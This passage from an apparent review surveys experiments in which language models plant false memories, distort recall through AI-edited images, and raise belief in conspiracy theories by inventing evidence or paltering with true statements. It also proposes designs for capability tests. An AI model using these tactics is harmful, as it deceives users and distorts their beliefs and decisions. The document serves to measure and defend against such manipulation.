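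### Falsehoods slipped into a discussion

A later experiment from much the same team included the honest conversation that the robbery study lacked. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. They then gave participants a short filler task and randomly assigned them to five groups of 36. One group read an honest summary of the article by GPT-4o, and another read a misleading one. Two more groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other. The fifth group did nothing further. The misleading versions mixed false claims with true ones.

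Everyone then answered 15 questions, each about whether a point had appeared in the original article. Ten were about real points and five were about the misinformation. People could answer yes, no or unsure, and rated their confidence in each answer.

The group with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. It is less clear whether misleading summaries increased false memories. The paper's abstract says they did, but Hedrih's report for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026), describes the increase as too small to rule out chance. With 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

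The comparison with the honest chatbot is more useful for a model test. Both groups discussed the same article with the same model, so a difference between them must come from what the misleading version did. The comparison with the summary is harder to interpret because a discussion may take longer than reading the summary and repeat a false claim several times.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their *correct* memories than people in the honest conditions. The robbery study found no such loss, with confidence in true memories averaging between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 3 in all four groups. A test that counts only false memories would miss a model that makes people doubt things they remember correctly.

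Here too, a "yes" answer may reflect a belief rather than a recollection, since people may have trusted the chatbot's account of the article. The test also came right after the conversation. Everyone who read a given article presumably faced the same five questions about misinformation, so the researchers must have chosen the false claims beforehand, as Chan and colleagues did.

### Edited pictures and videos

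Models that produce images can mislead people without making an argument. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, including family snapshots, news photographs and documentary pictures. After everyone had played Pac-Man for two minutes, one group saw the same images again, and another saw a set in which Adobe's AI tools had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. A third group saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original images, and a fourth saw such videos made from the altered set.

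Participants then had to say what the *original* images had shown. The questions came with a copy of the image with the relevant detail hidden.

| Second set | False memories | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| Videos of original images | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| Altered images | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| Videos of altered images | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The net effect of the altered images was 12.5 points, and turning them into videos raised it to 19.8. Animating the original images made no significant difference. Confidence in false memories was also highest for videos of altered images, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.5 in the control group. These effects occurred even though the second set was labeled "AI-enhanced" and the researchers had told participants to expect "filtered" versions, though not what the filter had changed.

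The drop in correct answers, from 66.2% to 43.8%, mostly reflects the rise in false memories, because both columns count answers to the same 12 questions. A person who wrongly remembers a smiling bride also loses a correct answer. The 12 unaltered images provide an independent check, and on those the four groups did not differ in false memories, correct answers or confidence. The edits seem to have changed memory only of the things they altered.

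The questions also covered both added and removed details, so the false answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no. A general tendency to say yes therefore could not produce these results. This is a clear improvement on the robbery study, where every false memory was a yes answer.

The experiment provides only narrow evidence about belief implantation, though. People saw two versions of the same picture within minutes and had to remember which detail belonged to which. Confusing them is an ordinary memory slip, and nobody had to accept a claim they had reason to doubt. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence on manipulated media, cites earlier research in which doctored photographs had a small but consistent effect on people's beliefs about past events. Researchers again made the edits. For model testing, the experiment does establish that a tester who looks only at text may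 underestimate a system that can also produce pictures.

### How far other research supports these results

The robbery, article and image experiments share four authors, including Loftus. As of late 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication of the robbery study. Neither chatbot experiment used a model newer than GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems. Newer models might be better at distorting memory, or might refuse to do it.

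The closest independent study is small and addresses a different question. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write a witness statement with GPT-4's help. For some, GPT-4 followed a protocol for interviewing witnesses and avoided leading questions, while the others used it without special instructions. An hour later, the two groups scored almost the same on a 50-question memory test (24.20 and 24.23).

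This is a null result for the protocol. It is not evidence that GPT-4 is harmless, because every participant used GPT-4 and nobody had told it to mislead them. People who used GPT-4 without the protocol judged the robber more harshly, but this was the only significant difference among four measures of interpretation, and with 28 people it could well be chance.

In its summary, MIT Media Lab says its studies reveal an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". None of the studies compared a chatbot with a human interviewer, so they don't support the word "unprecedented". Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people false information before a memory test, and its influence was comparable to a human's.

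### Turning the robbery study into a model test

Almost everything about the procedure could change, but the witness has to be human. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that models given ten human memory tasks had near-perfect memory by default, and that telling them to imitate people generally didn't help much. A simulated witness that remembers the whole film is no guide to how a real one would respond.

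The most important change is to let the model choose its tactics. Testers could give it a description of the film, a list of false details to plant and a time limit, and let it decide whether to presuppose a detail, assert it, claim that other witnesses saw it or return to it later. As in any capability test, testers would need strong elicitation. A fixed list of questions, such as the one Chan and colleagues used, could remain as a separate condition to show whether the model's own skill plants more false memories than the list does.

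The false details should vary between witnesses. Testers could write 20 plausible ones and randomly pick five for each conversation. The car would then be a target for some witnesses and an untouched detail for others. If, to use invented figures, 30% of the first group and 12% of the second later report a car, the model's net effect for that detail is 18 percentage points. The untouched details serve as a control, like the unaltered pictures in the image study, and account for details that people tend to get wrong anyway, such as the woman with the baby carriage in Loftus's film. Testers can also let the model choose freely from the list, because subtracting each detail's own error rate removes the advantage of picking an easy one.

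Testers should use the same event for several models and assign witnesses to the models at random. Each test should include an older model, so that testers can see whether a higher score reflects a more capable model or a more suggestible group of participants. This takes more people than the existing studies had. In Chan and colleagues' robbery study, which had 50 people per condition, individual scores in the two chatbot groups had a standard deviation of about 1.25 details. With that much variation, a test needs roughly 100 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a detail out of five, about the gap between the generative and scripted chatbots.

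One of the comparison conditions should use a human interviewer. In the fairest version, a trained person would type into the same chat window with the same targets and time limit, and earn money for each false memory, much as Liu and colleagues paid human persuaders in their quiz. If the model and the person do equally well, the model makes a known kind of manipulation cheaper, but if the model does much better, it adds a new capability. Another group should have a neutral conversation with the model about the film, for the reason that Dando and Adam's results suggest.

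Testers also need to score true recall, so the follow-up test should cover things that were in the film as well as things that weren't. Testers can then calculate both hit and false-alarm rates. The robbery study's 20 other follow-up questions might have allowed this, but the paper reports only how confident people were in their true memories. Testers could also ask for an open-ended account and score it against a list of facts, as Dando and Adam did. This would add evidence that doesn't depend on the tester naming the false detail. The account should come before the yes-or-no questions, which would otherwise reveal the details.

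Half of the witnesses in every condition should take their first test after a week. Comparing them with the witnesses tested twice would show how much of the control group's rise from 10.8% to 20.4% came from taking the earlier test.

Finally, the test could ask witnesses to make a decision that depends on the false detail, such as whether the police should spend time looking for a getaway car, because a false memory may not affect what someone decides. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors who were exposed to misinformation during a simulated deliberation. The misinformation affected their memory of the trial more clearly than their judgments of guilt and of the complainant's credibility. If the test scored memory alone, a witness who falsely remembers a car but wouldn't send anyone to look for it would count the same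 as one whose false memory sends the police after the wrong people.

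## Experiments in which models argue for false claims

Experiments on false memories of a robbery need participants who saw one, but many harmful beliefs concern things that hardly anyone saw, such as who planned an assassination or what a vaccine contains. Researchers study these beliefs with a simpler procedure. A participant states a belief and rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), talks with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the same statement again.

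### From correcting beliefs to promoting them

The procedure was first used to talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence for the participant to rate. The model then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the model.

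In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and treated participants lost about a fifth of their original belief. The second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant rebound. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

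Participants gave their own reasons, so the model could answer those reasons directly, which a printed rebuttal can't do. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes later work in which people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure when evidence was scarce, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The effects were smaller, at 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with a conversation about something else, and 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. The list alone therefore had an effect of only about one point. After the Trump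 shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advice not to jump to conclusions. A model allowed to invent evidence would not face this shortage, so results on correcting falsehoods are a poor guide to how well a model could spread them.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

In the four experiments of the 2026 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each of 3,996 Americans to a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the person was unsure about. To count as unsure, participants had to rate the theory between 25 and 75, and a language model had to judge that their written description was genuinely ambivalent. If the study had instead given believers the arguments against a theory and sceptics the arguments for it, any difference in the results could have come from differences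 between the two groups of people rather than from the arguments.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The fourth randomly assigned people to one of four newer models from different companies. The instructions allowed the model to make up evidence in every experiment except the third.

The table covers the participants whose model was told to argue for the theory. An automated judge decided whether the model tried to do so. Another model scored the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring below 40 counted as false.

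| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

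When the same models argued against the theories, belief fell by 12.1 points with the unguarded GPT-4o and 12.9 with the standard version. Neither drop differed significantly from the corresponding rise. Claude raised belief more than it lowered it (23.2 versus 17.1 points), Gemini lowered it more than it raised it (25.3 versus 16.1), and Grok was roughly even. On average, then, arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for them.

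That conclusion is less secure than the finding that models can raise belief at all, because the study had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues omitted one because the beliefs of such groups had barely changed in earlier work. But the earlier participants were believers, and the ratings of undecided people may drift more. If undecided people's ratings rose by a hypothetical 2 points without any persuasion, the unguarded GPT-4o's net effects would be 11.6 points for promoting a theory and 14.1 for correcting it, so correcting would be slightly more effective. Drift is much less likely to explain the whole 13.6-point rise in belief.

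Very large changes were more common toward the truth. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The scale may explain part of this difference, because people who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points and people who start below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

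Models that lied more were not consistently more persuasive. Claude had the largest effect of the newer models, although its share of false claims was about half of Gemini's. A count of false statements is therefore a poor proxy for persuasiveness. Lies may still help a model persuade, because the models differ in many other ways, including how often they complied.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. But in the robbery study, trust in AI did not predict false memories. A witness answering a question about a car may never consider whether to trust the chatbot, whereas someone listening to an argument has to decide how much weight to give it.

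### Trust in the model, and what people would post

Participants liked the misleading model better. Their trust in generative AI, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.52 when the unguarded GPT-4o promoted a theory and by 0.37 when it corrected one. They also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. They judged the two about equally unbiased. The standard GPT-4o produced a similar pattern, although the difference in trust fell just short of significance.

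Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against a theory was contradicting the participant. Whatever the cause, a developer could not have detected the problem from user satisfaction. A conversational format may also make people more likely to trust a misleading model. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

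In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted a person as publicly promoting the theory if the post supported the theory and the person rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50%.

After conversations that argued against the theory, the share of people who would promote it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations that argued for the theory raised the share who would promote it by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The same three models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

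One possible reason is that sharing a false story can damage a person's reputation, so people may want to be surer of a claim before posting it than before privately leaning towards it. The result also counts against the suspicion that participants just gave the ratings the researchers seemed to want, since such participants would presumably have offered to share the theory too. For a safety test, a rise in belief may therefore overstate how far a falsehood would spread. The result provides little evidence about private acts, such as refusing a vaccine or changing a vote, which don't require posting anything.

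### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues again used the standard GPT-4o, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments instead of allowing it to invent evidence. This constraint cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model remained about as good at correcting theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

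0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

About four of the roughly seven points that the constraint removed came from weaker arguments, and about three came from the model changing sides. Costello and colleagues emphasize the second cause more. The split is approximate because the model may have changed sides on the theories with the least true material to support them.

The comparison between the second and third experiments also isn't randomised. Costello and colleagues recruited the groups separately, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. They also didn't preregister the third experiment, meaning they filed no separate public plan for it in advance. But the model was about as successful at correcting theories in both experiments, which is reassuring because a group that was simply harder to persuade should have resisted those arguments too.

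A truth constraint could protect users of a company's own product, where the company writes the instructions, but it does nothing against a propagandist who writes their own. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept rather than a defence against determined misuse.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even under the constraint, the model raised belief in theories that were almost all false, mainly by making true statements. Suppose a theory holds that an agency covered up the cause of an accident. It may be true that the agency sealed some of the records, that a witness changed their account and that the agency lied about something else decades earlier. A model can lead the listener to a false conclusion by stating only these facts and leaving out the routine reason for sealing the records and the physical evidence for the official explanation.

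Costello and colleagues call this practice of misleading people with true statements *paltering*. To see how much it mattered, they looked at the quarter of promoting conversations in each experiment whose claims were most accurate. Belief still rose by 10.7 points with the unguarded GPT-4o and 11.5 with the standard version, close to the averages for all conversations. Under the truth constraint, it rose by 5.1 points.

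A monitor that checked the model's statements one at a time would pass many of these conversations, so a tester has to fact-check the conclusion the participant accepts as well as the statements that led to it. Developers looking for misuse in real conversations face the same problem, and it is harder there because nobody has written down which conclusion the model was arguing for.

### Refusal and inability

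GPT-5.2 behaved much like a model under a truth constraint, although its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points in the group where the researchers had tried to raise it.

Because of GPT-5.2's refusals, the study largely did not measure its ability to promote falsehoods, although the 14-point fall is evidence that it can change minds. The other three newer models could move people both towards a theory and away from it, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 could only move them away. However, the study did not measure this directly.

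The 21% of conversations in which GPT-5.2 did comply aren't enough to measure how persuasive it is. If the eight groups in the experiment were about the same size, there were only about 34 such conversations. The model may also have complied mostly on the more plausible theories, which would make it look more persuasive than it is, or argued less persuasively than it could, which would make it look less persuasive than it is.

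Removing GPT-4o's safeguards did not significantly change its effect on belief, but the standard version had rarely refused. With a model that usually refuses, such as GPT-5.2, removing the safeguards could turn a fall in belief into a large rise.

Testers should report both the average change in belief and how often the model tried to argue for the false claim. An average near zero could come from a model that always argues for the claim and convinces nobody, or from one that is very persuasive in half of its conversations and corrects the claim in the other half. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that both models were harmless.

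### Strengthening a belief and creating one

None of the four experiments shows a model giving people an entirely new belief, because participants had chosen the theory themselves and written down reasons for partly believing it. The selection also left out people who were sure the theory was false and people who had never heard of it, both of whom matter for measuring implantation.

Some participants did end up close to certain. One began at 49% on the claim that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft, rose to 99% after talking with the standard GPT-4o, and fell to 10% after a corrective conversation. Such large swings in one sitting may reflect the latest argument the person heard more than a settled belief.

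*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to implantation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third experiment, the last discussion was always about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. For some participants the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for the wrong answer. Others saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer as correct.

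After the conversation, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the one-line message. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance. Those who switched now endorsed an answer they had firmly rejected earlier in the session, rather than just leaning further towards one they already favoured.

It is less clear how much knowledge the model had to overcome. In the first two experiments, which used the same set of questions, participants got about 49% of the answers right before any advice, no better than chance. Confidence was evidently a poor sign of understanding, and someone who was 95% sure of a correct answer may have had little reason to be. The two-option format also makes persuasion easier, because a person who doubts one answer can only choose the other, whereas someone who begins to doubt the official account of an assassination can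 become unsure.

The study also helps explain why Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, when people were unsure of their original answer, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, where people were confident, it succeeded 57% of the time with false answers and 84% with true ones. People who know something about a question, or think they do, seem better able to spot a bad argument.

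The pattern is not fully consistent. The opening conversations of the third experiment showed no clear difference, and in a fourth experiment GPT-5 did somewhat better with true answers than false ones (78% against 63%), a difference just short of statistical significance. But if the pattern holds, the rough equality between promoting and correcting conspiracy theories may be specific to undecided people, the only group Costello and colleagues tested. It might be much harder for a model to convert a confident sceptic than to reinforce their scepticism.

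### Starting from a claim nobody has met

A test of implantation in the strict sense has to start with a claim that the participant doesn't already hold, and the surest way to get one is to invent it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The role of interdependent self‐construal in mitigating the effect of conspiratorial beliefs*, used an invented disease called "Dyspeptmeria" to study how conspiracy theories affect willingness to be vaccinated. Participants could not have heard theories about the disease beforehand. In one experiment, some were exposed to conspiracy content about it and others were not.

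A tester could invent an event for the model to argue for, such as a strike by lighthouse keepers in 1958. The tester would know that the claim is false, and believing it would do little harm. When participants first rate their belief in the claim, a 50 on the usual scale can mean that the evidence seems evenly balanced or that they have no idea, so they should also be able to answer that they have never heard of the event.

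Asking about the strike beforehand also introduces the idea of it, as Loftus's plain questions did with absent objects, so testers could ask about only some events in advance. They could pick each participant's events at random from a longer list, as with the false details in the proposed robbery test, and use the events left out as a control.

Accepting an unfamiliar claim from a usually reliable source is often reasonable, as it was for the Irish participants who believed their mothers. Another group should therefore read a single sentence stating that the strike took place, much like Jones and colleagues' one-line message. In an invented example, 5% of people believe the strike took place without being told about it, 45% believe it after reading the sentence, and 60% believe it after a conversation with the model. The conversation's net effect is 55 points, of which the sentence alone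 accounts for 40 and the model's skill at persuasion accounts for the other 15.

As in the robbery test, participants should answer an open question, such as what they know about lighthouse keepers in the 1950s, before giving a rating. A person who mentions the strike unprompted has taken in more than someone who only agrees that it happened.

Invented events are probably also the easiest falsehoods to plant, because nothing the participant knows contradicts them. A model could convince many people of the claim about the lighthouse keepers and still fail to convince anyone that a vaccine they have already taken is poison. To make the task harder, testers could have half of the participants first read a short article explaining that the keepers considered a strike in 1958 and voted against it. Before the model began to argue, the testers would check that these participants understood and believed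 the article. They would then know what belief the model had to change, which Jones and colleagues could not know about their confident students. If the model convinced 60% of the people who had read nothing and 10% of those who had read the article, most of its success would depend on people knowing nothing about the subject.

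## Turning an experiment into a capability score

An experiment like the one about the lighthouse keepers' strike produces ratings or yes-or-no answers from several groups of people. To compare one model with another, or with a limit set in advance, a developer has to reduce those answers to a number. For ratings, that number is usually the net effect, which is the average change with the model minus the average change in the comparison condition.

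Random assignment gives the groups nearly the same average starting rating, so researchers can also compare only the final ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of political persuasion, adjusting for each person's first rating to make the estimate more precise.

Some outcomes are yes or no from the start. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the main outcome was whether participants signed a petition. For such outcomes, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. The figures below are invented.

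| Condition | Accepted the claim | Did not accept it | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the model | 120 | 280 | 0.43 |
| Read a fixed text | 60 | 340 | 0.18 |

The odds ratio is (120 ÷ 280) ÷ (60 ÷ 340), or about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The first group was twice as likely as the second to accept the claim (30% compared with 15%), and the odds ratio is higher than 2 because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

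An odds ratio also leaves out how common the outcome is. A ratio of 2.4 could mean a rise from 1% to 2.4% of people, or from 50% to 71%. Akbulut and colleagues score their test in odds ratios against a group that read flip cards, but they also publish the underlying counts. Other testers should publish their counts too.

Odds ratios work less well for ratings. If a "yes" means ending above 50 on a 100-point scale, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as persuaded, but someone who moves from 5 to 45 does not.

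### What the comparison measures

Each comparison condition measures something different about a model. In the table below, the first three figures come from the 2025 political study, and the last comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study.

| Compared with | What the difference measures | Example | Difference |
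|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | Total effect | GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| A fixed text | What conversation adds | GPT-4.5 and a 200-word message it wrote | 3.6 points |
| An earlier model | Progress | GPT-4o from March 2025 and from August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| A human expert | Uplift over what people can already do | Leading models and elite debaters | 4.6 points |

A short leaflet could therefore have produced about two-thirds of GPT-4.5's total effect. But GPT-4.5 also wrote the leaflet, so the 3.6 points exclude any advantage it has as a writer. To measure what the model adds to a propagandist's existing means, an evaluation should compare it with the best fixed text a person can write.

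"No persuasion" can mean no conversation or a conversation about something else. In the debater study, the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, so the comparison between groups excludes any effect of simply spending time with a chatbot.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is convenient for a developer but can mislead over several releases. If each of five models is 2 points more persuasive than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but the fifth model is 10 points more persuasive than the model that preceded all five. The developer should therefore report the total effect alongside the comparison.

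### Models against debaters and canvassers

The debater study consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

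A weak human opponent would make any model look good, so Hackenburg and colleagues sought strong ones. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

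| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | The models' advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

A developer who had tested only against random workers would have reported nearly twice the uplift found against debaters. The result also depends on which models the analysis includes. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the models' average over three experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points behind the models that ran alongside them, and this is the figure to compare with the 4.1 points after coaching.

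The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could talk with the model, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's views, and see what the model would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

Slowing the models down and shortening their replies worked better. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can deliver in a few minutes, with little sign that they argue better per word.

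The size of the uplift therefore depends on the chat software, which stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner can paste in prepared answers, so the experiment may overstate the uplift over a well-organised human team. A model posing as an ordinary person on a messaging app would also have to write short, slow messages to avoid detection, and might lose its advantage as a result. It would still be much cheaper than a canvasser, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour.

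The study also measured how many people who initially opposed the proposal came to support it. After talking with a model, 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The odds of switching to support were roughly 1.8 to 2.9 times as high with a model.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. The paper describes this as more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, so that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference. Giving up a few pence is very different from changing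 a vote or a medical decision. Still, an outcome that costs participants money is better evidence than a rating alone, and other testers could copy this donation measure cheaply.

The score also depends on when the effect is measured, and a developer who publishes only the immediate figure reports the effect at its largest. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the opinion conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which cut the models' advantage to 1.5 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after one month.

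### Earlier comparisons with people

Liu and colleagues' quiz measured belief in particular falsehoods, which the debater study did not. When arguing for wrong answers, paid human persuaders lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it by 15.1, so Claude's uplift over the humans was 7.3 points. When both argued for the right answer, its uplift was 4.4 points.

The human persuaders were online participants with no special skill, and they wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Champion debaters would probably have narrowed the gap. The result also depends on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3's overall persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of people, although it was still better at getting quiz takers to choose wrong answers. That comparison reused the human results from the first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly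 assigned to a human or DeepSeek.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its confident wording, such as "completely" and "totally". The debater study found no support for this, since its models used fewer such words than people did. The tasks may explain the difference, because a listener in a quick quiz may have little to judge by except a confident tone, while a 14-minute policy discussion leaves time for facts.

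*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including Liu and colleagues' first experiment, and found no overall advantage for models over humans. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales could be combined. The average was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a rating with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point.

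The average result is rough parity, but it combines very different comparisons. The literature search ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve results involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven came from single written messages, which give a model no chance to answer objections. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. When they analysed model, format and topic together, models compared more favourably in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that twelve results are too few for such an analysis.

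The review shows that older models, mostly writing short messages, were about as persuasive as people. This doesn't contradict the debater study, which is much better evidence about a current model in a long conversation.

### How elicitation changes the score

In the debater study's opinion experiments, the researchers gave the models the instructions that had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study, which tested how much each of several methods adds.

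| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Choosing the best of several replies, companies' own models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

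The first figure is a projection from 17 models of different sizes. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways (post-training), size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. Post-training seems to matter more than size, because two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

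The facts-and-evidence instruction was one of eight approaches. The baseline instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches borrowed from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the baseline.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) also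 made small models more persuasive in simulated settings by rewarding them for success during training.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points for the average combination. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. If a developer had set a limit of 12 points on the overall shift, the average combination would pass and the most persuasive ones would fail, so a score from a weakly elicited model is too low.

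If a tester tries 20 instructions on 200 people each and reports the best result, luck will inflate it. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 20 equally good instructions would score about 3 points too high on average. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by using one part of their data to predict which combinations would be strongest, then measuring those combinations in another part. A tester with less data could choose the instructions in a pilot study and score the model on new participants.

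The best instructions for one outcome may be poor for another. According to the debater study, earlier work found that conversations full of information are good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told Claude to explain what an individual gift achieves. Similarly, instructions tuned on policy debates may not bring out a model's full ability to plant a false memory, because casually presupposing the event may work better than arguing that it happened.

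### Information, and how much of it is false

The 2025 study traced much of the persuasion to the number of checkable claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. This is stronger evidence of causation than an ordinary correlation because randomly assigned instructions produced the differences in the number of claims, but the instructions also changed other things about the conversation.

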